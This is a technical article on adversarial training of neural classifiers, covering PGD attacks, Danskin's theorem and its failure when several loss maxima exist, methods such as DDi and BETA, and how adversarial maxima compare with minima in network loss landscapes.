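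## What multiple maxima mean for adversarial training

Proving robustness requires finding the true maximum of the loss in the ball, which restarts can miss. Adversarial training only needs a perturbation at each step that produces a useful weight update.

For one image $x$ with true class $y$, the worst-case loss as a function of the weights θ is

$$\varphi(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

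The goal of training is to lower the average of φ over all images. Mądry and colleagues trace objectives of this form back to the statistician Abraham Wald. They value the objective because a small φ guarantees that the loss is small for every allowed perturbation. An approximate maximum gives no such guarantee, but the trainer can still use it to find which way to move the weights.

### One random start per visit

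Mądry's team ran PGD from a single random start each time an image came up in training. They saw no benefit in several restarts per batch, because the next visit to the image would bring a new start. A single start also takes much less computation. With the 7 steps they used on CIFAR-10, each visit takes 7 gradient computations for the attack and one for the weights, while 20 restarts would take 141 in total.

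Spreading restarts over many visits differs from running them all at once because each visit's attack faces a network with different weights, and later updates can undo what the network learned from one bad perturbation. To prevent this forgetting, Zhou and colleagues reused old perturbations when they trained the SoundnessBench networks.

A stronger attack doesn't always help training. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks on PGD examples, the networks predicted the same class for every image, although ordinary training made them accurate. For small ε, the loss was often linear enough that FGSM found nearly the same perturbations as PGD. At larger ε, FGSM is too crude, and training on its examples can lead to catastrophic overfitting.

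### Danskin's theorem

To lower φ by gradient descent, the trainer needs its gradient with respect to the weights. The difficulty is that changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, deals with this. It requires a closed and bounded set of perturbations, and a loss whose weight gradient exists and varies continuously with both the weights and the perturbation. If $S^*(\theta)$ is the set of all perturbations that reach the maximum, then φ changes in direction $h$ at the rate

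$$\varphi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta \in S^*(\theta)} h \cdot \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

If there is only one maximiser $\delta^*$, φ has an ordinary gradient equal to the weight gradient of the loss at $x + \delta^*$, so the trainer can treat the perturbed image as a fixed training example. The maximiser moves when the weights change, but this has no first-order effect because the loss around it is flat enough in the directions that the ball allows.

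The conditions don't hold for real networks, because ReLUs make the gradient jump and PGD returns only approximate local maxima. Madry's team argued that training would almost never land exactly on a jump. To deal with local maxima, they proposed considering only a part of the ball in which the local maximum is the highest point. A gradient descent step on the weights then lowers the highest loss in that part. However, that part changes with every PGD start, so the argument doesn't show that the highest loss in the whole ball falls.

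A bad inner solution can also stop training. Liang and colleagues note that the weight gradient at a point that isn't a maximiser can be zero even though φ could still fall. Suppose the loss is $\max(0, \theta\delta)$, with θ = 1 and δ between −1 and 1. The maximum is at δ = 1, where the weight gradient is 1. An attack that starts at δ = −0.5 stays there because the loss is flat, and the weight gradient there is also zero. Deng and colleagues found that attacks escape bad points less easily after many epochs of adversarial training, so this problem could matter more late in training.

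### Two maxima with conflicting weight gradients

Mądry and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from Danskin's theorem. They claimed that a small step against the weight gradient at any one maximiser lowers φ, unless that gradient is zero. This is true if the maximiser is unique, but can fail if there are several.

Consider a network with two weights, $u$ and $v$, and one pixel change δ between −1 and 1. The loss is

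$$L = \delta^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}u(1+3\delta) + v.$$

Both weights start at zero, so the loss is initially δ², which has a maximum of 1 at each end of the range and a minimum between them. At δ = 1 the loss is $1 + 2u + v$, so the weight gradient is (2, 1). At δ = −1 the loss is $1 - u + v$, so the weight gradient is (−1, 1).

A descent step using the first gradient lowers $u$, and one using the second raises it. If the attack ends at δ = 1, a training step of size 0.1 lowers the loss there by 0.5 but raises the loss at δ = −1 by 0.1. The worst-case loss goes up, as it would for any step size. The table continues the example, with the attack finding the highest maximum at each later step.

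| Training step | Attack ends at | $u$ after step | $v$ after step | Loss at δ = 1 | Loss at δ = −1 | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | δ = 1 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | δ = −1 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | δ = −1 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The 2017 proof shows that φ rises when the weights move along the gradient. The mistake is to conclude from this that φ must fall when they move the opposite way. At a tie, φ can rise in both directions, as it does here. Along (2, 1), it rises at a rate of 5, the larger of 5 and −1. Along (−2, −1), it rises at a rate of 1, the larger of −5 and 1.

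Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) published a counterexample to the claim in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. One of them, Volkan Cevher, teaches a very simple case in his lecture course *Mathematics of Data* (2023). The loss is $x\delta$, where $x$ is the weight and $\delta$ lies between −1 and 1, so the worst-case loss is $|x|$. At $x = 0$ every $\delta$ is a maximiser, and choosing $\delta = 1$ gives a weight gradient of 1, but moving $x$ in either direction raises $|x|$. This case looks harmless because the weight is already at its best value, but in the two-weight example, lowering $v$ alone would have reduced the loss at both maxima.

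The error matters even though exact ties are as unlikely as landing exactly on a ReLU's jump, because training takes steps of finite size. If the loss at δ = −1 had started at 0.95 instead of 1, the first step would still have raised it to 1.05. Such near-ties are common because losses concentrate. In the seminar talk *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, Cevher shows the same pattern as the 2017 histograms: perturbations from different starts stay well apart, while their losses cluster far above the loss of the unperturbed image.

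Near-ties do no harm unless the weight gradients also conflict, and in some classifiers they can't. Take a linear classifier with softmax probabilities and no negative pixel values. For two perturbed versions $x'$ and $x''$ of the same image, with class probabilities $p'$ and $p''$, the inner product of the two weight gradients is

$$\left[ (1-p'_y)(1-p''_y) + \sum_{i \neq y} p'_i\, p''_i \right] (x' \cdot x'').$$

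No factor can be negative, so a small step that lowers the loss at one maximum never raises it at another. The last layer of a deep network has the same form, with the previous layer's outputs in place of the pixels. If those outputs come from ReLUs, they aren't negative either. A small step that lowers the loss at one maximum can then raise it at another only if the effect of the earlier layers outweighs that of the last layer.

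### Whether random starts average out the conflict

If each visit to an image leads to a different maximum, the errors of single steps may cancel over time. In the two-weight example, random starts initially lead to each end half the time. The average weight gradient is (0.5, 1), and a gradient descent step with a learning rate of 0.1 would lower the losses at the two ends by 0.2 and 0.05.

Averaging works less well when one basin contains most of the starts. If more than two thirds of the starts led to δ = 1, the average step would raise the loss at the other end. In this example the imbalance corrects itself, because the valley moves towards δ = 1 as $u$ falls, and fewer starts then lead there. On average, $u$ settles near −0.44, where one third of the starts lead to δ = 1. The worst-case loss then falls as fast as it would if the trainer lowered $v$ alone, but it stays about 0.44 higher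 than if $u$ had remained at zero. The basins of a real network may not shift in a way that corrects the imbalance.

Cevher's $|x|$ example is even simpler to resolve. A pixel with zero weight doesn't affect the loss, so PGD leaves it at its random starting value. The gradient with respect to the weight equals that value, which averages to zero over many starts. Zero is the correct gradient at the minimum.

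In practice, training on one maximum at a time works well enough. Mądry and colleagues report that the loss on adversarial examples falls steadily during training. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that Danskin's theorem doesn't strictly apply when PGD solves the inner problem inexactly, but that adversarial training still seems to give good robustness. Cevher also tells his students that the lack of descent does not seem to matter in practice.

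This evidence fits the averaging account, but it fits other explanations too. A training curve shows the loss at the points that PGD reached, averaged over many images, so the loss at other maxima could rise unnoticed. The conflict may also be weak to begin with. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that Tashiro and colleagues measured, the distances suggest that two end points differed in only about 11% of the pixel values. Images that similar probably have similar weight gradients. A more direct test would compare networks trained with a new starting point at every visit to an image against networks that always use the same starting point for that image.

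### A direction that lowers every maximum

Latorre's team proposed a method that avoids the conflict, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). It computes several maximisers and looks for a change to the weights that lowers the loss at all of them. In the two-weight example, the steepest such direction is (0, −1), which lowers both losses at the same rate. This is the negative of the shortest weighted average of the two gradients, which has coefficients of one third and two thirds. The three steps in the table used the gradients in the same proportion, and they ended exactly where three DDi steps of the same size would have.

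On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that training with DDi was more stable than training with PGD and raised robustness faster early in training. These networks had smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values using averages over the current batch. On networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation, a common combination, PGD training did better, and the team says that current theory can't explain why. DDi also needs several attacks where PGD training needs one, so robustness may rise faster per epoch without rising faster per hour of computation.

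A later study casts doubt on how much DDi's better direction contributes. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan, Cevher and colleagues (2024) applied DDi to text classifiers. The attacks replaced words or letters in film reviews, and the table gives the accuracy of one language model, DeBERTa, under four of these attacks.

| Training | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
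|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 31.4% | 17.8% | 20.4% | 20.1% |
| PGD | 33.7% | 19.9% | 26.7% | 26.1% |
| Ordinary, with normalised gradients | 33.7% | 47.2% | 53.0% | 59.1% |
| DDi | 39.2% | 56.5% | 61.1% | 66.7% |
| DDi, after calibration | 31.8% | 18.4% | 23.1% | 22.9% |

DDi seemed to triple the accuracy under three of the attacks. But it made the model almost 100% confident in nearly every prediction, so small changes to the text barely affected the probabilities and gave the attacks little to guide them. Raina and colleagues traced this to a step in DDi that rescales the weight gradient to a fixed length. Ordinary training with the same rescaling produced most of the apparent gain without any adversarial examples.

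Raina and colleagues then divided the logits by a constant to bring the model's confidence closer to its accuracy, ran the attacks on this calibrated version, and tested the resulting texts on the original model. DDi's advantage over PGD training disappeared. This doesn't show whether the early gain on CIFAR-10 would also disappear, because they tested only text, and image attacks use gradients differently from attacks that swap words. But extreme confidence can also stall PGD, as defensive distillation showed, so the early gain would be more convincing if it remained after the same check.

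### Kinks in the worst-case loss

Several maxima also make φ harder to minimise by gradient descent. Convergence proofs usually assume a smooth function, whose gradient changes by at most some constant times the distance that the weights move. In the two-weight example, the worst-case loss is

$$\varphi(u, v) = 1 + v + \max(2u, -u),$$

which has a kink at $u = 0$. Just to the left its gradient is (−1, 1), and just to the right it is (2, 1). The difference has length 3 however close together the two points are, so no such constant exists. The loss at each fixed δ is perfectly smooth in the weights. The kink appears because the worst perturbation switches from one end of the range to the other.

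The jump can be larger when the two maxima are farther apart. If moving the perturbation by a distance $r$ changes the weight gradient by at most $Mr$, then the jump is at most $M$ times the distance between the maxima. In the example, $M$ is 1.5 and the ends are 2 apart, which gives exactly 3. In an l2 ball of radius $\varepsilon$, no two maxima are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, so the jump is at most $2\varepsilon M$. A larger $\varepsilon$ therefore allows larger jumps, which is one reason to begin training with a small $\varepsilon$ and raise it gradually. The end points that Tashiro and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 were only about a third as far apart as opposite corners of the box. If that is typical, the limit on the jump is also about a third of what the size of the box suggests.

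Kinks don't disappear when the loss is linear in the pixels, but they become smaller. The worst-case loss is then

$$\varphi(\theta) = L(\theta, x, y) + \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i(\theta)|,$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient at pixel $i$. It has a kink wherever one of the $g_i$ changes sign. At that moment the worst value of a single pixel flips from one edge of its range to the other, while the rest of the perturbation stays the same. Training meets many small kinks instead of a few large ones.

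Gradient descent with a fixed step size can't settle at a kink. Suppose $v$ stays fixed in the two-weight example and the trainer changes only $u$, in steps of 0.1 times the gradient. From $u = 0$, the weight moves to −0.2 if the attack ends at δ = 1, then to −0.1 and back to 0, and the cycle repeats. The worst-case loss keeps returning to 0.2 above its minimum. Halving the step size halves this error, so the trainer has to reduce the step size over time. In the 2017 experiments, the adversarial loss on CIFAR-10 dropped sharply whenever the team reduced the step size. Kinks may have contributed, but ordinary training shows similar drops because the random choice of batches also keeps the weights moving.

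Kinks are much less of a problem when the loss is convex in the weights. *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (2023) explains that the weight gradient at any maximiser is then a subgradient of φ, meaning the slope of a flat surface that touches φ at the current weights and never rises above it. A short enough step against a subgradient brings the weights closer to every minimum, even if it raises φ, so convergence doesn't require every step to lower the loss. This guarantee doesn't extend to deep networks, because their loss is not convex in the weights.

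### Wide maxima and high maxima

Random starts also affect which maxima the network learns to resist. If the attack reaches maximum $k$ from a share $q_k$ of the ball, the average training step follows the gradient of

$$\sum_k q_k\, L_k(\theta),$$

with the shares held fixed. This is an average over the maxima, weighted by the size of their basins, and not the loss at the highest one. Suppose 99.9% of starts lead to a loss of 2 and the rest to a loss of 5. The average is 2.003, so training hardly takes the higher maximum into account.

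If all the maxima have similar losses, the average loss is close to the highest, so it makes little difference to the loss which of the two training lowers. When the average and highest losses differ, training mostly on wide maxima protects the network against attackers who use random starts, because their attacks tend to reach the same maxima. It protects less against an attacker who knows where the rare maximum is.

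*Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020) makes the spread of perturbations part of the objective. For each image, the attacker chooses a whole distribution of perturbations instead of a single one, and training lowers the average loss over that distribution. Without any further condition, the best distribution would put all its weight on the global maxima, which brings back the original problem. The method therefore rewards the attacker for entropy, a measure of how spread out the distribution is. If λ is the strength of this reward and the attacker may use any distribution, the best one has a density proportional to

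$$e^{L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)/\lambda}.$$

Under this distribution, a region's combined weight depends on both its loss and its size, and λ sets the trade-off between them. Suppose one region's loss is 1 higher than that of a region a million times its size. The smaller region receives about 2% of their combined weight when λ = 0.1 and 99.8% when λ = 0.05. The regions' weights also shift gradually as the network changes, which smooths out the kinks. At the tie in the two-weight example, the average gradient over this distribution is (0.5, 1), and a small step against it lowers the loss at both ends.

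Nobody can compute this distribution exactly for a real network, so the paper uses simpler families of distributions. One version fits a separate distribution to each image. Another trains a second network that takes an image and returns a distribution. A third gives that network random numbers as an extra input, so it produces different perturbations for the same image. The set of allowed distributions may not meet the conditions of Danskin's theorem, so the paper needs extra assumptions to justify training on the attacker's best distribution.

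Robey, Latorre and co-authors instead looked for higher maxima. Their method, BETA, attacks each image once for every wrong class, as MultiTargeted does. It then trains on the perturbation that gives a wrong logit the largest lead over the true one. Cevher reports BETA's results on CIFAR-10. The table shows accuracy at the best and last epochs, under whichever of five attacks lowered it most.

| Training | No attack, best epoch | Attacked, best epoch | Attacked, last epoch |
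|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71% | 43.64% | 39.45% |
| BETA, 5 steps | 87.02% | 41.44% | 41.02% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

With 10 steps, BETA was only 0.7 points more robust than PGD training at the best epoch, but 4.7 points more robust at the last. The PGD-trained network lost robustness on test images late in training, a problem known as robust overfitting, while the BETA networks barely changed. Stopping PGD training at the right time gives most of the benefit with much less computation, since BETA runs nine attacks per image when there are ten classes. BETA also replaces the cross-entropy loss with the margin loss in the attack, so the comparison can't isolate the gain from searching several maxima.

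## The comparison with local minima in neural network training

Mądry and colleagues found many separate maxima with nearly the same loss and compared this to a "folklore belief" that training works because the loss, as a function of the network's weights, has many local minima with very similar values. Some theory and experiments supported this belief in 2017. Later work has found exceptions and cast doubt on whether the minima are really separate.

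### The spin-glass model

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, networks were small and training was unreliable, so many researchers preferred methods with convex losses. People who later trained larger networks noticed that repeated runs performed about equally well. In *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014) tried to explain this with the spherical spin glass, a model from the physics of irregular magnets. Its energy is a sum of random interactions between groups of $H$ variables:

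$$E(w) = \frac{1}{\Lambda^{(H-1)/2}} \sum_{i_1, \dots, i_H = 1}^{\Lambda} X_{i_1 \dots i_H}\, w_{i_1} \cdots w_{i_H}, \qquad \frac{1}{\Lambda} \sum_{i=1}^{\Lambda} w_i^2 = 1.$$

Each $X$ is an independent draw from a normal distribution, and the condition on the right keeps the variables on a sphere. In the comparison with a network, the $w_i$ are weights, Λ grows with the network's size, and $H$ is the number of layers of weights. A network with two hidden layers has $H = 3$.

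The output of a ReLU network has a similar form. It is a sum over all paths from an input to the output, and each active path contributes its input value times the product of the weights along it. Turning this sum into the spin-glass energy takes several assumptions:

- Every path has its own independent random input, although in a real network each pixel feeds many paths.
- Every path is active with the same probability, although in a real network the input determines which ReLUs are on.
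- The network has few distinct weights, and they appear about equally often across its connections.
- The squares of the weights have a fixed sum.

Choromanska and colleagues call some of their assumptions possibly unrealistic. The correct labels contribute at most a constant to the resulting formula, so the shape of the model's loss surface doesn't depend on what the network has to learn.

Mathematicians had already worked out where the minima of this model lie. The global minimum has an energy of about $-\Lambda E_0$. In a large model, practically all other local minima lie between that value and $-\Lambda E_\infty$, where

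$$E_\infty = 2\sqrt{\frac{H-1}{H}}.$$

Points above this band where the gradient is zero are almost always saddle points with many downhill directions, so gradient descent can leave them.

How similar the minima are depends on the number of layers, $H$. For $H = 3$, $E_\infty$ is 1.633, and solving the paper's formula for the expected number of minima gives an $E_0$ of 1.657, so even the worst local minima are within 1.5% of the lowest energy. For $H = 10$, the values are 1.897 and 2.135, a gap of 11%. With few layers, the minima in this model therefore have energies that are both similar and nearly optimal. Unlike a histogram of restarts, the theory also covers minima that no run reaches.

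Later researchers put less emphasis on the link to real networks. In *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (2020), Baskerville, Keating and colleagues extended the analysis beyond ReLUs but described the original assumptions as very strong. According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), more recent work uses functions like spin glasses as simple landscapes for studying gradient descent, and no longer derives explicit links to networks.

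### A thousand training runs per width

Choromanska's team also trained real networks. They shrank the MNIST digits to 10 by 10 pixels and trained 1,000 networks from random starting weights at each of five widths, from 25 to 500 hidden units. After they rescaled the test losses so that the averages matched across widths, the spread was smaller for wider networks. They concluded that poor local minima are a major problem for small networks but matter less as networks grow.

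This experiment has the same design and limitation as the 2017 restarts. Its 1,000 runs can easily miss minima that fewer than about 0.3% of random starts lead to. The histograms also show test loss, while the belief is about training loss. The correlation between the two fell from 0.76 at 25 hidden units to 0.41 at 500, so test loss is a weaker guide to the minima that training found in wide networks.

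The trained networks are also a poor test of the spin-glass theory. They had one hidden layer, which corresponds to $H = 2$. The energy is then quadratic, and its only minima on the sphere are two opposite points with equal energy. The theory predicts many minima in a narrow band only when $H \geq 3$.

### Similar losses and different predictions

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. The finished networks reached similar losses and accuracies but made different mistakes. The weights of any two were nearly at right angles, like the end points of the 2017 attack. But networks saved at different moments of one training run mostly made the same predictions.

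Two networks with 90% accuracy can't disagree on every image, because both are usually right. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong classes, they would disagree on

$$0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 \times \tfrac{8}{9} = 18.9\%$$

of ten-class images. Fort and colleagues found that real pairs stayed below this limit. Their disagreement was still large enough to explain why averaging the predictions of several networks improves accuracy.

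Adversarial examples with similar losses can also differ, since two perturbations can have the same cross-entropy but push an image towards different wrong classes. But on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that Tashiro and colleagues attacked, the end points of different runs had similar logits. Those end points resembled each other more than independently trained networks do.

### Bad minima

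The belief isn't true of every network. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, studied a network that learns to copy another network. The target is a sum of $k$ ReLUs with weight vectors $v_i$ at right angles to each other, and the learner is a sum of $n$ ReLUs. The loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_x \left[ \frac{1}{2} \left( \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(0, w_i \cdot x) - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \max(0, v_i \cdot x) \right)^2 \right],$$

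where the inputs $x$ follow a normal distribution. When $n = k$, the learner can copy the target exactly, so the global minimum is zero. Safran and Shamir proved that the loss nevertheless has worse local minima for every $k$ from 6 to 20.

For their proof, they ran ordinary gradient descent until the gradient almost vanished at a point whose loss was clearly above zero. Using arithmetic with guaranteed precision, they verified that the loss curved upwards in every direction there. They then used a bound on how quickly this curvature can change to prove that a true local minimum lay very close by.

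Gradient descent also reached such minima easily. In 1,000 runs for each network size, a high share got stuck, and that share grew with $k$. With one spare unit, far fewer runs got stuck, and with two or more, none did. A larger learner helped only when it had spare units. The target grew along with the learner as $k$ increased, so these results do not contradict the finding that larger networks have fewer problems.

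When training a network, one can add units until bad local minima become rare. An attacker cannot do the same, because the network and the number of pixels are fixed. Raising ε would enlarge the search space, but it would also change the problem, since ε defines which perturbations are allowed.

Other bad minima resemble gradient masking. *SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data* (2017) proves that a simple ReLU network can have a bad local minimum on any finite training set with two linearly separable classes. In the construction, at least half of the examples turn off every hidden unit, and the network classifies the rest with enough confidence that they contribute no loss. The gradient is therefore zero, and training can't leave the minimum. PGD gets stuck in a similar way on defensively distilled networks.

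Even a minimum with the lowest possible training loss can give a network that performs poorly on new data. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) used the training images, without their labels, to construct starting weights from which ordinary training reaches such a minimum. By contrast, training from independent random starts tends to find networks that perform about equally well on new data.

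Random starts tend to avoid such unusual points. This helps in training but is a problem when evaluating a defence, because the points that random restarts miss may be adversarial examples.

### Curved paths between trained networks

The folklore belief that there are many local minima has held up less well than the belief that their losses are similar. The loss usually rises steeply along a straight line between the weights of two trained networks. *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues, 2018) and *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues, 2018) showed that a curved path can avoid this barrier. Garipov's team fixed the two networks as the ends of a curve and adjusted the rest of the curve to lower the average loss along it. Researchers call the existence of such low-loss paths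 mode connectivity.

Fort and colleagues also built a low-loss path between networks and found that accuracy stayed nearly constant along it while the predictions changed, so the path joined networks that behaved differently. In *Exploring Neural Network Landscapes* (2024), three CIFAR-10 networks had very high loss barriers on the straight lines between them, but almost none on the straight lines from each to the same fourth network.

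Recent results suggest that the connected region is larger. In *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025), the training loss stayed below 0.006 along a whole path between two CIFAR-10 networks. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) reports a path between two models that add numbers modulo 97, with a loss below 0.0015 throughout. It conjectures that all the weights with a loss this low form one connected region for that task. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) extends the evidence to generative and contrastive models. Each low-loss path connects only one pair of networks, so it can't prove that the whole region is connected.

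If the conjecture is right and holds more widely, many supposedly separate minima are points in one connected region of low loss. A 2026 survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, still describes networks from different random starts as distinct modes with high barriers between them. Both descriptions can be correct, because a barrier on the straight line between two networks doesn't rule out a low-loss path around it.

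### Barriers that come from the order of the units

Some barriers exist only because the same hidden units appear in a different order. Suppose a network has to return its input $x$ and does so with two ReLUs:

$$\max(0, x) - \max(0, -x) = x.$$

The first unit has incoming and outgoing weights of 1, and the second has incoming and outgoing weights of −1. Swapping the units changes the weights but not the function. Halfway between the two versions, all four weights are zero and so is the output. If the average of $x^2$ is 1, the mean squared error is 0 for both versions and 1 at the midpoint.

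Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, developed three algorithms that reorder the units of one network to match those of another. After reordering, they found no loss barrier along the straight line between the weights of independently trained ResNets on CIFAR-10. They argue that the loss surface often has nearly a single basin once one allows for reordering, though they also give a counterexample.

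According to *BUMP* (2026), their method worked only for networks with layer normalisation, which rescales each layer's values, and only when the networks were 16 to 32 times wider than usual. Jordan and co-authors extended the result to other networks in 2022. *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) explains that they found the units of an averaged network can vary too little in their output even after matching, and rescaled the units to correct this. In 2025, Theus and co-authors found the first such straight lines for transformers by allowing a broader class of transformations than reordering.

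*Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) describes another experiment, which removed the symmetry by fixing some weights of each unit so that units were no longer interchangeable. Straight low-loss lines connected independently trained networks of this kind without matching, which supports the idea that reordering causes many of the barriers. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) notes that, without matching, straight lines between ordinary networks still typically cross a loss barrier.

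### High-loss paths between adversarial examples

In the 2017 work, the loss falls along the line segment between two adversarial maxima, whereas it rises along the line between two trained networks, which are minima. In both cases the vectors from the origin to the two end points are nearly perpendicular, so the midpoint is closer to the origin than the end points are. For perturbations, the origin is the unperturbed image.

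Kim and colleagues applied the curve method to adversarial examples. Their curves worked almost perfectly for a single image, but less well when one curve had to work for two CIFAR-10 images under an l1 limit. On average, 62% of the points on a curve fooled the classifier on both images when the images came from the same class, and 78% did when they came from different classes.

They describe their work as the first systematic study of such connections. *NAG* (2017) gave an earlier hint of them. It trained a second network to turn random numbers into perturbations. When the input moved gradually between two sets of these numbers, the perturbation changed smoothly and the fooling rate stayed high.

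These experiments measured how often points on a path fool the classifier, while the criterion in the work on trained networks is that the loss stays close to its value at the ends of the path. A closer comparison would measure the loss of an adversarially trained network along an optimised curve between two maxima.

Even a path with almost no dip in the loss would not show that the maxima are close to optimal. The toy model with 784 independent pixels has such paths, although the loss falls by half on the straight line between two typical end points. These paths change the differing pixels one at a time, first those whose change raises the loss and then those whose change lowers it. The loss dips slightly while each pixel changes, but the other pixels stay fixed, so it never drops more than about 0.9 below the lower end point, out of a total of about 788.

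The same kind of path leads from a typical end point to the global maximum of 862. PGD with small steps doesn't find this path, because moving each pixel along it would at first lower the loss.

A separate question is whether two images with the same predicted class are connected by a path that stays in that class. Fawzi and colleagues always found such a path in their experiments (*Classification regions of deep neural networks*, 2017). *Topological properties of basins of attraction* (2020) restates a proof that such paths always exist for certain networks whose layers never get wider, but the proof excludes ReLUs. *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026) examines whether closed loops within a class can also be filled in without leaving it.

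Vrabel and colleagues used a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet to measure barriers on straight lines between such images, with 5,000 pairs of each kind. They computed the loss for the class that both images share, so a high value means the network no longer recognises that class.

| Pair of images | Mean highest loss | Median highest loss | Mean rise above the higher end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two real images | 2.27 | 1.79 | 1.00 |
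| A real image and an adversarial one | 5.82 | 5.99 | 5.19 |

They could bypass the barriers in both cases, but the paths to adversarial images needed more corrections. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian et al., 2023) also reports that confidence in the shared class falls to nearly zero on the straight line between a real image and an adversarial one.

These paths don't have to stay inside a perturbation ball. Even if a region is connected, the part of it inside the ball may not be, so the results don't establish that the adversarial examples around one image are connected.

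### Coordinates and corners

The spin-glass argument gives less reason to expect similar loss values in the inner maximisation than in training, because it becomes more reliable as the number of variables grows. The images in the 2017 experiments have hundreds or thousands of pixel values, while modern networks have millions of weights or more. Choromanska and colleagues considered poor minima a problem for the smallest networks in the 2014 experiment, which had about 2,750 weights, close to the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image.

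The box also removes one reason to expect bad stopping points to be rare. In the interior of a space with thousands of dimensions, a local minimum needs the loss to curve upwards in every direction. A stationary point with a high loss is unlikely to meet this condition, so it is usually a saddle that gradient descent can leave. A corner of the box is a local maximum, whatever the curvature, as long as the loss rises towards the outside of the box at every pixel. In the toy model, every corner meets this condition, including the worst one, where the loss is only 706.

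In practice, a PGD run ends only close to a local maximum, and training likewise often stops at a point that is not an exact local minimum. Fort and colleagues note that weights keep growing during training with the cross-entropy loss, because larger logits lower the loss on images the network already classifies correctly.

### Symmetry

The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues had a layer of 1,024 units. These can be arranged in 1,024! orders, or about 10^2,640, without changing the network's output. Reordering alone therefore gives training an enormous number of separate solutions with exactly equal loss.

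Pixels have no general symmetry of this kind, because swapping two of them usually changes the image. The closest counterpart is a free pixel, whose value doesn't affect the loss. Similar losses at different adversarial maxima therefore need another explanation, such as many small effects that average out or an increase in loss that all runs share.

A loss barrier between two trained networks may disappear when the hidden units of one are reordered. The dip in loss between two adversarial maxima is more informative in one respect, because an attacker can't remove it by reordering pixels, though a curved path may avoid it.

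### The floor of the loss and the cost of a miss

In training, cross-entropy can't fall below zero, so if several networks reach a training loss of 0.006, no other weights can improve on them by more than 0.006. Safran and Shamir could tell immediately when a run was stuck because they knew that the best possible loss was zero. An attack provides no upper limit on the loss, so when 100,000 restarts on an adversarially trained network all end near 0.5, the true maximum could be 0.5 or 5.

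The missing limit matters little when the attack succeeds, since the attacker then doesn't need a higher maximum. The comparison with training works well for someone who only wants an adversarial example. Both searches need only one good enough point, and if most random starts lead to similar values, almost any run will do. This is also the part of the belief with the most experimental support, for both attacks and training.

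The comparison doesn't hold for someone who wants to show that a network is robust. Choromanska and colleagues argue that missing the global minimum doesn't matter in training and that finding it may even lead to overfitting. But in a robustness test, the point an attack misses may be the one that changes the label. Someone training a network can detect one of Liu and colleagues' bad minima by testing the network on new images. There is no such check for an evaluator whose restarts all fail, who can only try a stronger attack or look for a proof that the network is robust.
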